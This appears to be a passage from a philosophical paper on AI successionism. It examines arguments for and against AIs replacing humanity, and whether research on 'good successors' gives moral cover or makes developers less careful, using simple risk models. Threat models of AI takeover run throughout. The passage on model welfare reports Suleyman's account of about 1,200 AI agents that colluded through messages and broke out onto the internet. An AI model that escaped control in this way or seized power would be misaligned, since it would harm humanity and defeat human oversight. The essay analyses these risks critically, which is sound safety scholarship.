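The claim that humans are in the way looks much less plausible once we consider the rest of the universe. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, but suggests that humans could keep the solar system and a large share of other resources. The AIs would give up very little under this arrangement, as they would with the small utopia that Finnveden hoped for.

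A reader of Nina Panickssery's LessWrong post *Why I am not a successionist* (2025) proposed a more generous deal, in which people with ordinary values would get everything within a billion light years and those with grand utilitarian ambitions would get the rest. If the reachable universe extends about 10 billion light years, as another reader suggested, the first group would get only a thousandth of its volume.

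A strict maximiser would still want to use our star, because it too could power happy digital minds. But anyone who gives living people even slight extra weight would let us keep it, so the argument supports expansion by AIs far better than it supports replacement. The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that the prospect of human-like lives continuing after our deaths could make our own lives more meaningful, which is a reason to create AI offspring but not to hasten our own end.

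The difficulty with any such deal is that humans couldn't enforce it once AIs controlled nearly everything. Someone in the same discussion replied that people with ordinary values don't want to risk everything they care about for a small chance of somebody else's utopia.

### Rights and consent

In the Astral Codex Ten post *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams. Alexander asks whether we should use a computer virus that could stop them, and bets that even Larry Page would say yes.

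He explains this by appealing to basic rights to life, liberty and property, which he thinks take priority over anyone's claim to be superior. If he is right, premise 3 is false, because we may not do some things even to produce more value. Almost nobody thinks, for example, that a surgeon should kill a healthy visitor for his organs, even to save five patients.

Shiller can reply that he never proposed force. If people freely chose to have artificial children until no humans remained, nobody would have violated their rights, and Alexander says he would be most willing to accept replacement if it came about without force. But a few couples in each generation could prevent extinction by continuing to have human children, and the majority might lose patience with them. One reader of Panickssery's post thought that most people might eventually regard having an unenhanced child as abuse. In that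 case, the majority's consent would not make replacement voluntary for parents who disagreed.

Bentham's Bulldog has a bolder reply, about political power rather than survival. Nearly all future minds may be digital, perhaps a quadrillion for every human, and if humans insist on staying in charge, they may deny all those minds a say. Adults already deny children the vote and leave most decisions to representatives. So even if losing control is bad for people, billions of other beings might benefit for each person who loses it.

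Losing a vote is much less serious than losing one's life, so this argument wouldn't justify a takeover that killed people. It also relies on minds that don't exist yet. Many philosophers believe we don't wrong a merely possible being by not creating it, though we could wrong it by creating it and making it miserable. One participant in the discussion of Panickssery's post used this asymmetry to argue against successionism. Another was unconvinced because he was very glad to exist and thought similar beings would be too.

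Even without settling that dispute, we can separate how to treat digital minds from whether to create them. If a quadrillion of them existed, we would owe them a great deal. But somebody has to choose beforehand whether to create them, and whoever does so could decide the outcome of every later election.

### Uncertainty and decisions that nobody can reverse

Christiano prefers to keep humans in charge largely because they could still create a successor later. A commenter made much the same point to Barnett, arguing that even a total utilitarian should support alignment for this reason. Barnett disagreed, arguing that people alive today will die within decades and leave the world to a new generation anyway, so delaying AI means choosing one set of replacements over another. He thinks people who see delay as the neutral option are assuming that human values are special.

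Someone else in the discussion observed that waiting keeps good options open only if the people in charge will eventually make reasonable choices. That is a fair limit on the argument, because an option that nobody will ever use is worth nothing.

Bentham's Bulldog goes further and treats moral uncertainty as a reason for handover, because humans may never work out the right answers on their own. Population ethics shows how much could depend on those answers. Totalists say every life worth living makes the world better, while critical-level theorists say a life does so only if its wellbeing exceeds some threshold. Suppose a civilisation creates a trillion lives, each with a wellbeing of 1, and the threshold is 10. A totalist counts a gain of 1 trillion, while a critical-level theorist subtracts 10 from each life and counts a loss of 9 trillion.

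An AI that confidently acted on the wrong theory could therefore cause what it would itself consider a disaster if it knew better, but so could a human government. Bentham's Bulldog would hand over control only to AIs that keep revising their values, and only after strong evidence that they are not scheming, are excellent at philosophy and have done well with smaller decisions, such as running a company. They should also have stable preferences, which the essay says current models lack.

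These conditions are sensible, and anyone who sets them concedes that replacement is not welcome now. But a successionist could accept all of them and wait. Uncertainty is a reason for a maximiser to be careful about timing, but it gives her no reason to prefer humans once the doubts are gone.

### Preferring one's own kind

Panickssery objects to successionism because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her family to strangers. She wouldn't sterilise or kill her relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people. She doesn't claim that only biological humans can have value, and agrees that such a claim would be hard to justify.

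Panickssery can accept very gradual change if each generation endorses the next one and gives birth to it, as happened when our ape ancestors evolved into humans. She contrasts this with a scenario in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become wise and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. She also says that if extinction were almost inevitable, it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor. So at least one person accepts the main idea behind successor research while firmly rejecting successionism.

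The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice*, defended this sort of loyalty against the charge of speciesism. He denied that there is any cosmic point of view from which humans are important or unimportant. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we rush to save them simply because they are human. We can do this because humans matter more to us, without claiming that they matter most to the universe.

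Williams also thought that this preference differs from racism. When racists had to justify themselves, they usually made further claims that were false, such as that black people were less intelligent. "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason without any such support. He admitted that the preference could still be a prejudice, since a critic could say that the lack of support merely shows how deep the prejudice goes.

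One successionist reply came from a reader of Panickssery's, who told her that if she is happy for her grandchildren to replace her, she is already a successionist of a kind, and "We're merely talking price." But the terms of replacement matter a great deal. A man who will gladly leave his house to his daughter can still refuse to give it to a burglar, and his refusal isn't a disagreement about price.

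Another reader, who was not a successionist, pointed out that people also have an inborn urge to hurt their opponents and rightly work to suppress it. So calling a preference natural doesn't justify it. That is true, but we suppress the urge to hurt people because acting on it harms them. Preferring human descendants to AIs that nobody has created doesn't harm anyone in the same way.

The LessWrong essay that criticised Faggella's "potentia" urged people to defend their own slice of the universe without having to justify themselves in objective terms. But if all desires are equally legitimate, the strongest party wins. The hardest reply in the discussion came from a reader who asked why the founders of AI companies shouldn't defend theirs the same way, and then the AIs, until the AIs owned everything.

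Partiality needs limits to avoid this result. I may favour my children over yours, but not by taking your children's food. Under that limit, a founder who wants to build a successor isn't entitled to impose it on everyone else. However, the same reader noted that AIs could take over gradually without violating anybody's property rights, for example by continually outbidding us. Stopping that would require restricting trades that both sides agree to, and loyalty to one's own kind doesn't settle which trades to restrict.

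Loyalty also comes in degrees. Another commenter felt no more attachment to humans 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AIs. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, gives a formula for concern that fades in this way, which he devised mainly for AIs but extends to people:

S = Σ c · w

Here w is a being's wellbeing, and c is how much of your identity it carries, including your memories, relationships and character. You multiply the two for each being and add up the results. An egoist sets c at 1 for herself and 0 for everyone else. A utilitarian sets it at 1 for every sentient being, so she should let herself be replaced by anything that would produce slightly more wellbeing. Hendrycks wants something in between, in which beings that carry the same piece of your identity share the credit for it.

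Because beings share the credit for carrying a person's identity, the values of c never add up to more than 1, however many beings there are. Suppose humans with a wellbeing of 10 carry all of a woman's identity, so S is 10, and only a fifth of it would survive if AIs replaced them. AIs with a wellbeing of 40 would then give an S of 8, whether there were a thousand of them or a quadrillion, and she should refuse the replacement. If their wellbeing were 60, S would be 12 and she should accept. Under this form of partiality, huge numbers of AIs can't justify replacement, but high enough wellbeing can. It also gives little weight to traits that all humans share, so it supports loyalty to friends and family much better than loyalty to the species.

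### The AIs that people are likely to build

Premise 2 is only that AIs could live better lives, so a successionist who defends an actual replacement has to show that the AIs replacing us would live better lives.

Alexander has several doubts about this. Consciousness might come with any sufficiently capable mind, or with only a few kinds. In humans it seems closely linked to brain waves, and AIs have nothing like them. Many copies of one model might work together more like a hive than a nation of individuals. Art may come largely from people's urge to show off, so an AI built for a narrow goal might never make any.

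He doesn't expect people to solve the problem by merging with AI either. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program alone, but after that the human no longer added anything.

Barnett is more optimistic that AIs could be conscious. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness may have evolved more than once. Several leading theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and an AI could process information in the same way. Since AIs learn from human writing, he expects their goals to be less alien than making paperclips.

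But a conscious civilisation could still be miserable. One of Barnett's readers suggested that fear and stress might help AIs do their work, in which case these feelings could be common. A total utilitarian should find a miserable civilisation worse than an empty galaxy.

Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* defends likely AIs more directly. It says that today's models are humble, cooperative and kind because developers trained them to be, whereas evolution rewarded humans for selfishness. It leans towards the view that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. But a humble and cooperative AI would not seize power, so a takeover would be evidence that the AI's kindness was shallow. The comparison is also with people who seize power, and an AI could be better than a dictator but still much worse than a free society.

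Doubts of this kind are good reasons not to welcome replacement by the AIs we are likely to get, but they don't address the moral question. Shiller warns that relying on them alone is precarious, because a better understanding of minds might remove them.

### Which moral views lead to replacement

Total utilitarians can't object to replacement in principle. They can oppose it today because the AIs might be unconscious or unhappy and nobody could reverse the mistake. But if they became confident enough that the AIs would produce more wellbeing, and that humans were preventing this, they would have to welcome even a violent takeover.

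People who believe in strong individual rights can reject a violent takeover however happy the AIs would be, but they have no objection if humanity dwindles away by free choice. People who are partial to their own kind have a reason to resist even a voluntary decline, at least on behalf of descendants they care about. People who think we owe nothing to beings who may never exist can deny that possible AIs have any claim on us, though they will owe something to AIs that do exist.

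Valuing the human species for its own sake rules out extinction, but it protects few people. Shiller points out that a token number of humans in small communities would preserve the species, and AIs could have everything else.

A paper showing that some AI would be a valuable successor gives most readers no reason to want it to replace them, because most people don't accept that value alone should decide the question, regardless of who loses. AI researchers may differ. Panickssery believes that a large fraction of people working on AI safety and alignment would endorse replacement by a sufficiently aligned and advanced AI. If she is right, many of the people best placed to build a successor already accept that value should decide, a moral premise the research leaves out.

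## Does the research make successionism more respectable?

The charge of moral cover depends on the idea that a paper can lend support to a conclusion that doesn't follow from it, if enough readers skim it or already want the conclusion to be true. In October 2025 the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit described why people who work on AI might want successionism to be true, and the charge is strongest when it draws on his account.

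### People who build what they fear

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit sets aside whether successionism is true and asks why it might spread. He starts from a theory in which the brain predicts what will happen and tries to reduce its errors. Two beliefs that clash also produce errors, which people feel as discomfort. An idea that removes the clash tends to catch on, even if it is false.

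Kulveit thinks the people who build AI feel this discomfort most. Most of them know the basic argument that humans would probably not stay in control of minds much more powerful than their own. They are helping to make such minds anyway, yet like nearly everyone, they want to see themselves as good people. They may also feel sad that human skills will soon count for less, and fear ending up on the losing side of history. He expects the discomfort to grow as powerful AI gets closer.

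An engineer in this position is more likely to tell herself that the risk is low than to become a successionist. But if she comes to think a takeover is likely, she can no longer reassure herself this way. Successionism would still comfort her, because on that view the takeover is a good outcome and she is a hero for bringing it about.

Kulveit says that successionism gives people who build humanity's replacement "moral cover for what would otherwise be recognized as evil". The charge against successor research is that it gives cover to successionism itself. Kulveit doesn't accuse successor researchers of this, but he does say that philosophy can produce plausible arguments for almost any conclusion, and that most people can't tell sophisticated reasoning from sophisticated nonsense. An engineer looking for relief might find it enough to know that a serious person had written a paper about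 good successors, without having to understand it.

He also says that successionists often use a motte-and-bailey. They claim that the kinds of succession we are likely to get, if nobody prevents them, are good, but when challenged they retreat to the more modest claim that some form of succession may happen one day and may even be desirable. Successor research defends something close to the modest claim, so it could make that retreat easier.

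However, Kulveit himself grants the modest claim. He writes that some future version of humanity may want to hand over control, though he thinks people should first become much wiser, individually and collectively. One commenter complained that this concedes too much, because many successionists would say they never meant anything else. The commenter may be right about tactics, but to deny the modest claim, Kulveit would have to say that no successor could ever be acceptable, however good it was and however long people had thought about it. It seems better to grant the claim and ask successionists to stick to it.

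### Explaining a belief instead of answering it

The most detailed objection to Kulveit's essay came from a commenter who thought he had argued in the wrong order. The commenter wrote that it is bad form to psychologise your opponents before responding to their arguments. Kulveit lists some counterarguments, but in an appendix. The commenter would have preferred three separate posts: a neutral one on how ideologies spread, then a rebuttal of successionism, then an account of why successionism in particular might spread.

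The same commenter said that one could write a similar essay about AI safety. It could describe how people who believe that AI may kill everyone also get to be heroes doing the most important work in history, with a ready explanation for why outsiders don't listen. None of this would show that they are wrong about AI.

Kulveit replied that he had overlapping concerns about the ideology around AI doom, and notes on it, but that other people had already written good posts about it for the same audience. He had found that readers don't see the point of an abstract account without a case study, though he accepted that he could have used several examples instead of one. He also said that explaining how almost any ideology spreads tends to weaken it. This admission is damaging, because a method that weakens true and false beliefs alike can't help anyone tell them apart.

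Another commenter doubted that most successionists ever felt the fear or sadness that Kulveit describes, because they assumed from the start that progress is good. Moravec fits this description better than he fits Kulveit's. He was cheerful about replacement in the 1980s, when no one was close to building a machine that could threaten humanity, so he can't have needed much relief from guilt about building one. Kulveit could reasonably answer that he is explaining why the idea spreads now, not who first had it, but then his essay explains little about the best-known successionists.

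### How a careful paper could help

If Kulveit is right about the demand for comforting ideas, successor research could help meet it by lending authority, supplying vocabulary and criteria, and making the subject ordinary.

The research can lend successionism authority. Suppose an engineer tells a friend that it might be fine for AI to replace us, and the friend is horrified. The engineer can answer that Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI, wrote an essay called *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* The title presupposes that it sometimes is. This answer can make the engineer's view seem more respectable even if neither of them knows that Christiano treats such an AI only as a plan B, and rejects the idea that we should be happy with whatever our AIs choose to do.

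Daniel Faggella's podcast shows how a person can lend authority without agreeing. According to the notes The Trajectory published with his episode, Joe Carlsmith doesn't see AI as humanity's replacement and hopes people can use it to think more clearly and do better philosophy. Yet his episode is the fifteenth in a series about posthuman intelligences that deserve to steer the future, and someone who reads only the guest list will see that a well-known thinker on alignment took part. However, successionists can find several eminent names without quoting anyone who studies fallback plans. The astronomer Martin Rees, who has no connection with successor research, is on the same list, and Richard Sutton has a Turing Award.

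Talking about moral patients and option value makes a successionist sound informed, while saying "I don't care if AI kills us" makes them sound like a crank. But the most successful phrase in the debate, "worthy successor", did not come from this research, since Moravec was using it in 1994.

Criteria seem more dangerous than phrases. If philosophers agreed on five marks of a good successor, a company could announce that its latest model had four of them. Customers already see benchmark scores for mathematics and coding, and the company could present a score for fitness to succeed humanity in much the same way. This would be a misuse of the list, because a model with only some of the marks might be a terrible successor, but the list would have made the misuse possible.

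People stop being shocked by ideas they often hear discussed calmly. At AI Safety Camp in 2023, a participant worked with several versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4 to write *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, an essay on Christiano's question of whether an unaligned AI might be morally valuable even by our own lights. In June 2026, Bentham's Bulldog published "We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs", which argues for handing most high-stakes decisions to AI. Bentham's Bulldog wrote it as a visiting scholar at Forethought, whose newsletter sent it to subscribers. The headline omits the conditions that the AIs must first be "aligned, coherent, and well-tested", which appear in smaller type underneath.

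Familiarity could do harm even if every reader understood every paper perfectly, so it is the hardest of these effects to guard against. It is also the hardest to measure, because AI improved enormously over the same years and people would probably have started talking about successors anyway. Kulveit points to chatbots as another cause. They now spread mild versions of the idea, usually as talk of "partnership" with humans or "cosmic evolution", and they have far more readers than any philosopher.

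### What successionists rely on

If successionists were drawing on this research, we would expect their arguments to change after it appeared. The dates are mostly evidence against such influence. Moravec published *Mind Children* thirty years before Christiano's essay. Larry Page's defense of digital life at a party in 2015 and Derek Shiller's 2017 academic argument for replacement also came before the essay.

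Sutton is the most useful case because he argued for much the same view before and after 2018. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes a 2015 talk in which he imagined that everything fails and AI kills us all, then asked whether it is "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". In 2023 he said more directly that we should not resist succession. He told Jacobin that biological extinction was not the point, since our understanding and consciousness could go on "without meat humans".

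Sutton's favourite argument also suggests that he wasn't drawing on Christiano. In a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton compares AIs to children and says he doesn't think there is "anything sacred about human DNA". The comparison with children is the most popular argument among successionists, and Christiano had attacked it seven years earlier in the essay they might go to for support.

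Guillaume Verdon came later, in 2022, but his argument rests on thermodynamics and Ronald Fisher's theorem about natural selection. He could have written it without any philosophical work on which AIs would be valuable.

Some influence is harder to rule out with Faggella. His essay on governing AI came after Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, and so after Christiano's essay. Their definitions of a good successor are also similar, since both men ask whether you would choose to put that AI in charge.

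But this is an obvious way to define one, and the two men differ on nearly everything else. Christiano is most interested in whether an AI would be generous to a civilisation in our position, while Faggella talks about consciousness and creative power. According to Futurism, Faggella made his case to the Wall Street Journal by ridiculing the idea that opposable thumbs would be the source of all moral value until the heat death of the universe. That is much closer to Page's complaint about speciesism than to anything in Christiano's work.

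Kulveit's essay provides an independent check, because he looked for materials people might use to build a successionist ideology. He quotes Moravec, Sutton, Faggella, Verdon, Marc Andreessen and the founders of Mechanize, but no research on which unaligned AIs would be valuable. He does list arguments that AIs may be conscious or deserve moral consideration, so he thinks some academic work is being used this way, but that work is about how to treat AIs, not which of them should succeed us.

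All of this is better evidence about where successionists get their views than about how their audience sees them, and respectability depends on the audience. A journalist who has heard that philosophers study good successors might give Faggella a more polite hearing, even if Faggella never cited those philosophers.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether the research itself makes people more accepting of AI replacing humanity, or whether only careless use of it does. Researchers could test this by randomly dividing several hundred people who work in AI into three groups. The first would read Christiano's whole essay, the second a few paragraphs of it with all the conditions removed, and the third something unrelated. Everyone would then say how acceptable it would be for AI to replace humanity. If only the second group was more accepting than the third, the fault would lie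 mostly with people who quote the research badly. If the first group was too, those who do the research would have a more serious problem.

### Matthew Barnett's path to Mechanize

One person, Matthew Barnett, connects the research with the building of AI. He wrote sympathetically about unaligned AIs in 2023 and 2024, and by 2025 he had co-founded Mechanize, which aims to automate all work. A critic could say his career confirms the charge.

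Barnett knew Christiano's essay well. In *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, Barnett (2023) told readers of a forum for effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do the most good) that he disagreed with most of them about existential risk from AI, and on many separate points. When a critic urged him to read Christiano during the discussion, which took place in December 2023, Barnett said he had read the essay when it came out and had just reread it.

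They then disagreed about which of them the essay supported. The critic had recommended it for arguing that AIs built in the ordinary way might have little moral value. Barnett thought its main point was the one he had been making, that unaligned AIs might be valuable even if we would prefer aligned ones. Both had a fair case. This is some evidence for the charge, because a careful essay with a mixed conclusion can encourage a reader who already leans towards its more welcoming half.

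The numbers they exchanged point the other way. The critic thought that an unaligned AI that took over might achieve 10 to 30% of the value of a future under human control. Barnett, who said he hadn't thought much about the exact figures, gave these:

| Outcome | Value to Barnett |
|---|---|
| Aligned AI, built tomorrow | 100% |
| Aligned AI, built in 100 years | 50% |
| Unaligned AI, built in 100 years | 25% |
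| Unaligned AI, built tomorrow | 15% |

The man who later founded Mechanize put the value of unaligned AI within his critic's range and below Christiano's guess of 25%. He and his critic agreed fairly closely on that value but disagreed about how fast to go. The critic wanted humans to keep control and think for a long time before deferring to anyone.

The difference comes from the 50% in the second row. Barnett cares more about people alive today, and about their communities and values, than about humanity as a species, and much of what he cares about will be gone in a century. Suppose waiting 100 years would guarantee aligned AI. On his figures, building AI tomorrow is still better if it has more than about a 41% chance of being aligned. The threshold would be 50% if he thought unaligned AI was worth nothing. But if he thought a century's delay did no harm, he should wait unless AI built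 tomorrow was certain to be aligned. His answer therefore depends mostly on his dislike of delay, and only a little on his sympathy for unaligned AIs.

In his later analysis of unaligned AI, Barnett also quoted Christiano mainly to disagree with him. He thought Christiano was too suspicious of AIs' likely goals, and traced his own sympathy to utilitarian leanings and a very large moral circle. Those leanings would have drawn him both to the subject and to a favourable answer. He may also have founded Mechanize for ordinary reasons, such as expecting automation to make people rich.

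Even if the research did influence Barnett, his career alone can't show how often this happens. We notice him because he founded a company that alarms people, whereas Christiano went to the Alignment Research Center after writing the most influential essay on the subject. To learn whether the research affects what people go on to do, we would have to track everyone who worked on the question and compare them with similar people who never thought about it.

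A reader of Barnett's 2024 analysis offers more telling evidence. He wrote that misaligned AI "not being clearly bad" was one of the reasons he had been moving from AI safety to animal welfare. He had started moving before he read the piece, and he still thought that AI would ideally be aligned, though with utilitarianism. But someone looking for new successionists would miss the effect he describes, because people who come to think an AI takeover might be all right may move to other work without ever speaking in favour of a takeover.

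### What silence would do

So far the research seems to give successionists a little support, but it may also hinder them. Kulveit complains that arguments for accepting AI as our successor often leave out the hard questions, such as what would make an AI morally valuable, who has the right to decide, and what should happen if people don't agree to be replaced. Researchers who work on AI successors study the first question, and the more carefully they answer it, the fewer AIs seem likely to qualify as morally valuable.

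Christiano's test for a good successor is demanding, since an AI whose future was worth half as much as ours would fail it badly. Scott Alexander's doubts about AIs in Astral Codex Ten can also serve as a list of conditions. Someone who has read such a list is better able to ask an enthusiast whether an AI feels anything, whether it would make anything beautiful without being asked, and how the enthusiast knows.

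If careful people refused to discuss good successors, Faggella would still hold symposiums, and attendees would hear only from those who found the idea exciting. Kulveit himself thinks that flat denials of AIs' moral status are unsound and will fail as AIs begin to argue for themselves. He wants "smart, viable pro-human ideologies" instead. Developing one seems to require first working out what is valuable about people and which of those things an AI might share.

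This defence is limited because criteria only restrain people who intend to apply them. Sutton doesn't propose to test his successors before they take over, so a stricter test makes no difference to him. The research is more likely to influence people who are undecided and think reasons matter. Many people in AI companies are probably like this, but they are also the most likely to be impressed by a respectable paper.

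### The same charge against AI welfare

Researchers who study AI welfare face a similar but much more public accusation. In a blog post quoted by The Key Executives, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called the study of whether AI models could become conscious "both premature, and frankly dangerous". He thought it would add weight to the idea of AI welfare, worsen unhealthy attachments to chatbots, and give people one more thing to be divided about. He objects to what the public will come to believe because serious people are studying the question, which is very close to the charge of moral cover.

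In September 2026 he turned from studying AIs to training them. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, objects to the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. Anthropic trains Claude on this document, which tells it that its moral status is deeply uncertain. Suleyman makes three complaints:

1. The reasoning is circular. Anthropic teaches Claude to express uncertainty about its inner life, so Claude's doing so is no evidence that it has one.
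2. The training encourages Claude to act like a person with preferences and a sense of self, and people will respond to it as one.
3. Consciousness probably depends on biology, so calling the question uncertain makes two unequal possibilities look equal.

He worries most about control. He describes an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents, told only to get a high score on a benchmark, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and broke out onto the internet. He asks readers to imagine such agents also believing that humans had unfairly imprisoned them. He says controlling an AI like that "may well be impossible".

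Suleyman doesn't accuse anyone of bad motives. Business Standard's *Microsoft AI chief says Claude training risks making AI harder to control* (2026) reports that he credited Anthropic with "seriousness and good faith" and thought it had made a mistake. He has not softened his position since then. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026), he said in December that Microsoft would not adopt similar protections and that he would oppose them for as long as he had the job.

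Anthropic set out its position before this dispute. *Exploring model welfare* (2025) says that human welfare is at the heart of the company's work, but that its models can now communicate, plan and pursue goals, so it is time to ask about their experiences too. It calls this an open question. Anthropic's constitution, as Suleyman quotes it, calls the issue "live enough to warrant caution". This reasoning doesn't require certainty, just as someone who hears a noise in a building about to be demolished doesn't need to be sure that somebody is inside before she asks the crew to wait.

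Suleyman is right about the circularity. If a company trains a model to say it wonders about its feelings, its saying so tells us nothing about whether it has any. But this only removes one piece of evidence for consciousness and doesn't add any against it. He writes in his essay that the science isn't settled, which fits badly with his flat statement that AIs are not conscious.

His argument about control also depends on a claim he hasn't proved, that the agents in his example would have behaved worse if they had believed they had rights. They conspired and broke out without, as far as he says, any such belief. The philosopher William MacAskill, in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, recommends nearly the opposite approach. He would train AIs to be very risk-averse, pay them for their work, and build institutions that let humans make credible contracts with them. An AI that can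 get some of what it wants by cooperating has less reason to rebel. If MacAskill is right, taking AIs' interests seriously could make them easier to live with.

Suleyman's remedy is surprisingly mild compared with his earlier attack on the research. In The Tribune's *Will have disastrous impact on humanity* (2026), he proposes that companies keep speculation about an AI's inner life out of its training, assess that question separately, and publish the results for public review. That standard would allow an essay on good successors but rule out training an AI to think of itself as humanity's heir. The two cases overlap somewhat, because companies train their models on text from the internet, which includes such essays. But an essay that makes up a tiny part of the training data will probably affect a model far less than a document a company has written to shape the model's character.

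### What Bengio would make a crime

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, would use the law as well as argument against the most extreme successionists. The journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed him in autumn 2023 for Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*. When Lovely brought up Page's charge of speciesism, Bengio replied that Sutton had made the same arguments and that they gave him "the creeps". He thought this "should be criminalized", as human cloning is.

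Lovely asked what the crime would be. Bengio answered that it would be bringing about, or working towards, "AI systems that could overpower us and have their own self interest by design". He would therefore punish people for building such systems, while Page and Sutton could go on saying what they liked. The definition also requires both the power and the deliberate self-interest, so a company that built a very powerful AI and sincerely tried to make it obedient would be innocent, even if that attempt failed.

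Bengio's reason for wanting such a law also explains why moral cover would matter even if few people became successionists. He had come to think that solving alignment would not be enough, because a small minority want AIs that are independent of us, and one of them could deliberately apply a safe method unsafely. Futurism's *Intelligence gives power. So who's going to control that power?* describes a later CNBC interview in which he placed some of these people in an elite "fringe" of the technology industry. If he is right, how many people agree with Page matters less than whether colleagues and investors would refuse to help them.

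Most successor research would be legal under Bengio's rule. Christiano, for example, wrote an essay, and Julian Stastny trained small models to give worse advice about bombs. But the rule's phrase "work towards" is broad. Lavazza and Vilaça want robots that could carry on without us and might one day defeat a rogue superintelligence. A prosecutor could reasonably ask whether such robots could also overpower humans.

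## Would it make developers less careful?

The moral hazard charge is about developers who could obey the law Bengio proposes and still become careless. Such a developer might never try to build an AI to overpower people, but she might cut a month of testing because losing control now seems less terrible to her.

Successor research tries to make a takeover less bad without making it less likely, so it is closer to insurance than to better brakes. Insurance, the textbook case of moral hazard, doesn't change the danger itself. Better brakes make an accident less likely, and when drivers respond by going faster, economists usually call it risk compensation.

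### How much lost caution would cancel the benefit

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how much less careful developers could become before the research did net harm. Let a future under human control be worth 1 and a takeover by a worthless AI be worth 0. Let p be the chance of a takeover, v the value that the research adds to a takeover, and d the increase in p if developers become less careful.

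Without the research, the expected value of the future is 1 − p. With it, the expected value is

(1 − p − d) + (p + d)v

Subtracting the first from the second gives the net gain:

pv − d(1 − v)

The term pv is the improvement in takeovers that would have happened anyway. The rest is the cost of the extra takeovers, each of which replaces a future worth 1 with a future worth v. The research breaks even when

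d = pv / (1 − v)

If p is 30% and v is 0.1, the research does good on balance as long as it raises the chance of a takeover by no more than 3.3 percentage points, to 33.3%. If v is 0.01, the limit falls to 0.3 points.

The smaller value of v may be more realistic, because v averages over everything that could happen to the research. Suppose there is an even chance that a company ever uses the findings, a one-in-five chance that the findings then work on the AI that takes over, and a gain of 0.1 if they do. Then v is 0.01. Developers could become less careful even if none of this happens, because an article about a method that nobody ever uses might still reassure them.

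The model covers only the value of the long-run future. If a takeover also harms living people by an amount worth 1, each extra takeover loses 2 − v, and the margin falls from 3.3 points to 1.6. But some people think an unaligned AI's future would be worth something even without the research. If that future is worth 0.25 without the research, roughly Christiano's guess in 2018, and 0.35 with it, the margin is 4.6 points before counting any harm to living people.

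The chance of a takeover matters just as much, and one person's estimates of it can vary a lot with the conditions. *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (Infobae, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. In November he said that if the industry built AI as fast as it could, a takeover would be something like a coin flip. The table gives the break-even rise in risk, in percentage points, for those figures and for the 30% used above.

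| Chance of takeover (p) | v = 0.1 | v = 0.01 | v = 0.1, with harm to living people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 15% | 1.7 | 0.15 | 0.8 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 5.6 | 0.5 | 2.6 |

People who expect an AI takeover have the best reason to pursue a fallback plan, while those who think a takeover is unlikely should worry more that the plan's harms will outweigh its benefits.

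### What the developer believes

A developer's caution depends on how valuable she thinks an AI takeover would be, even if she is wrong. Suppose a future under human control is worth 1, and launching a model now would gain her 0.05. If she thinks a takeover would be worth nothing, she will accept up to a 5% chance of one. If she thinks it would be worth 0.5, she has half as much to lose and will accept up to 10%.

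Suppose she is right about the 0.5 and takes all the risk she is willing to take. The expected loss is still 0.05, because a 10% chance of losing 0.5 is as bad as a 5% chance of losing 1, so the extra risk cancels the whole benefit of a better successor. If she is wrong and a takeover would be worth only 0.1, the expected loss nearly doubles, from 0.05 to 0.09. So research that made successors slightly better could do a lot of damage if it led developers to think the successors would be much better. The gain of 0.05 may also be hers alone, in profit or fame, while everyone else shares the loss.

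Her belief doesn't affect every decision. At a 2% risk she would launch on either view, and at 20% she would launch on neither.

Matthew Barnett's figures from 2023 give a more realistic case. They imply that, because he sympathizes with unaligned AI, he should accept about nine percentage points more risk of misalignment to avoid a century's delay. That increase is larger than any margin in the table, but his figures were rough answers to a hypothetical question.

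Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* contains a model of how an AI company might choose its level of risk. In the simplest version, the company's expected utility is

e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

Here C is the AI's capability, measured by its value to the company, and S is the amount of safety work. The first factor, e^(−C/S), is the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The constant k is how much better life without AI would be than the catastrophe. If S is greater than k, the company does best by setting C equal to S − k.

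Trammell uses the model to show that safety work can lower the chance of survival. Suppose k is 5. When S is also 5, AI is too dangerous to be worth building, so nobody builds it and survival is certain. If S rises to 10, the company sets C at 5 and the chance of survival drops to 61%. He compares this to the history of flight. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes.

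Successor research would lower k if the catastrophe is a takeover and the research makes a takeover look less bad, because the gap between a takeover and life without AI would narrow. Suppose a takeover now looks better by 1 to the company with S at 10 and k at 5. Its k falls to 4, which gives it less reason to hold back, so it raises C to 6. The chance of avoiding a takeover then drops from 61% to 55%, even though the technology is no more dangerous than before.

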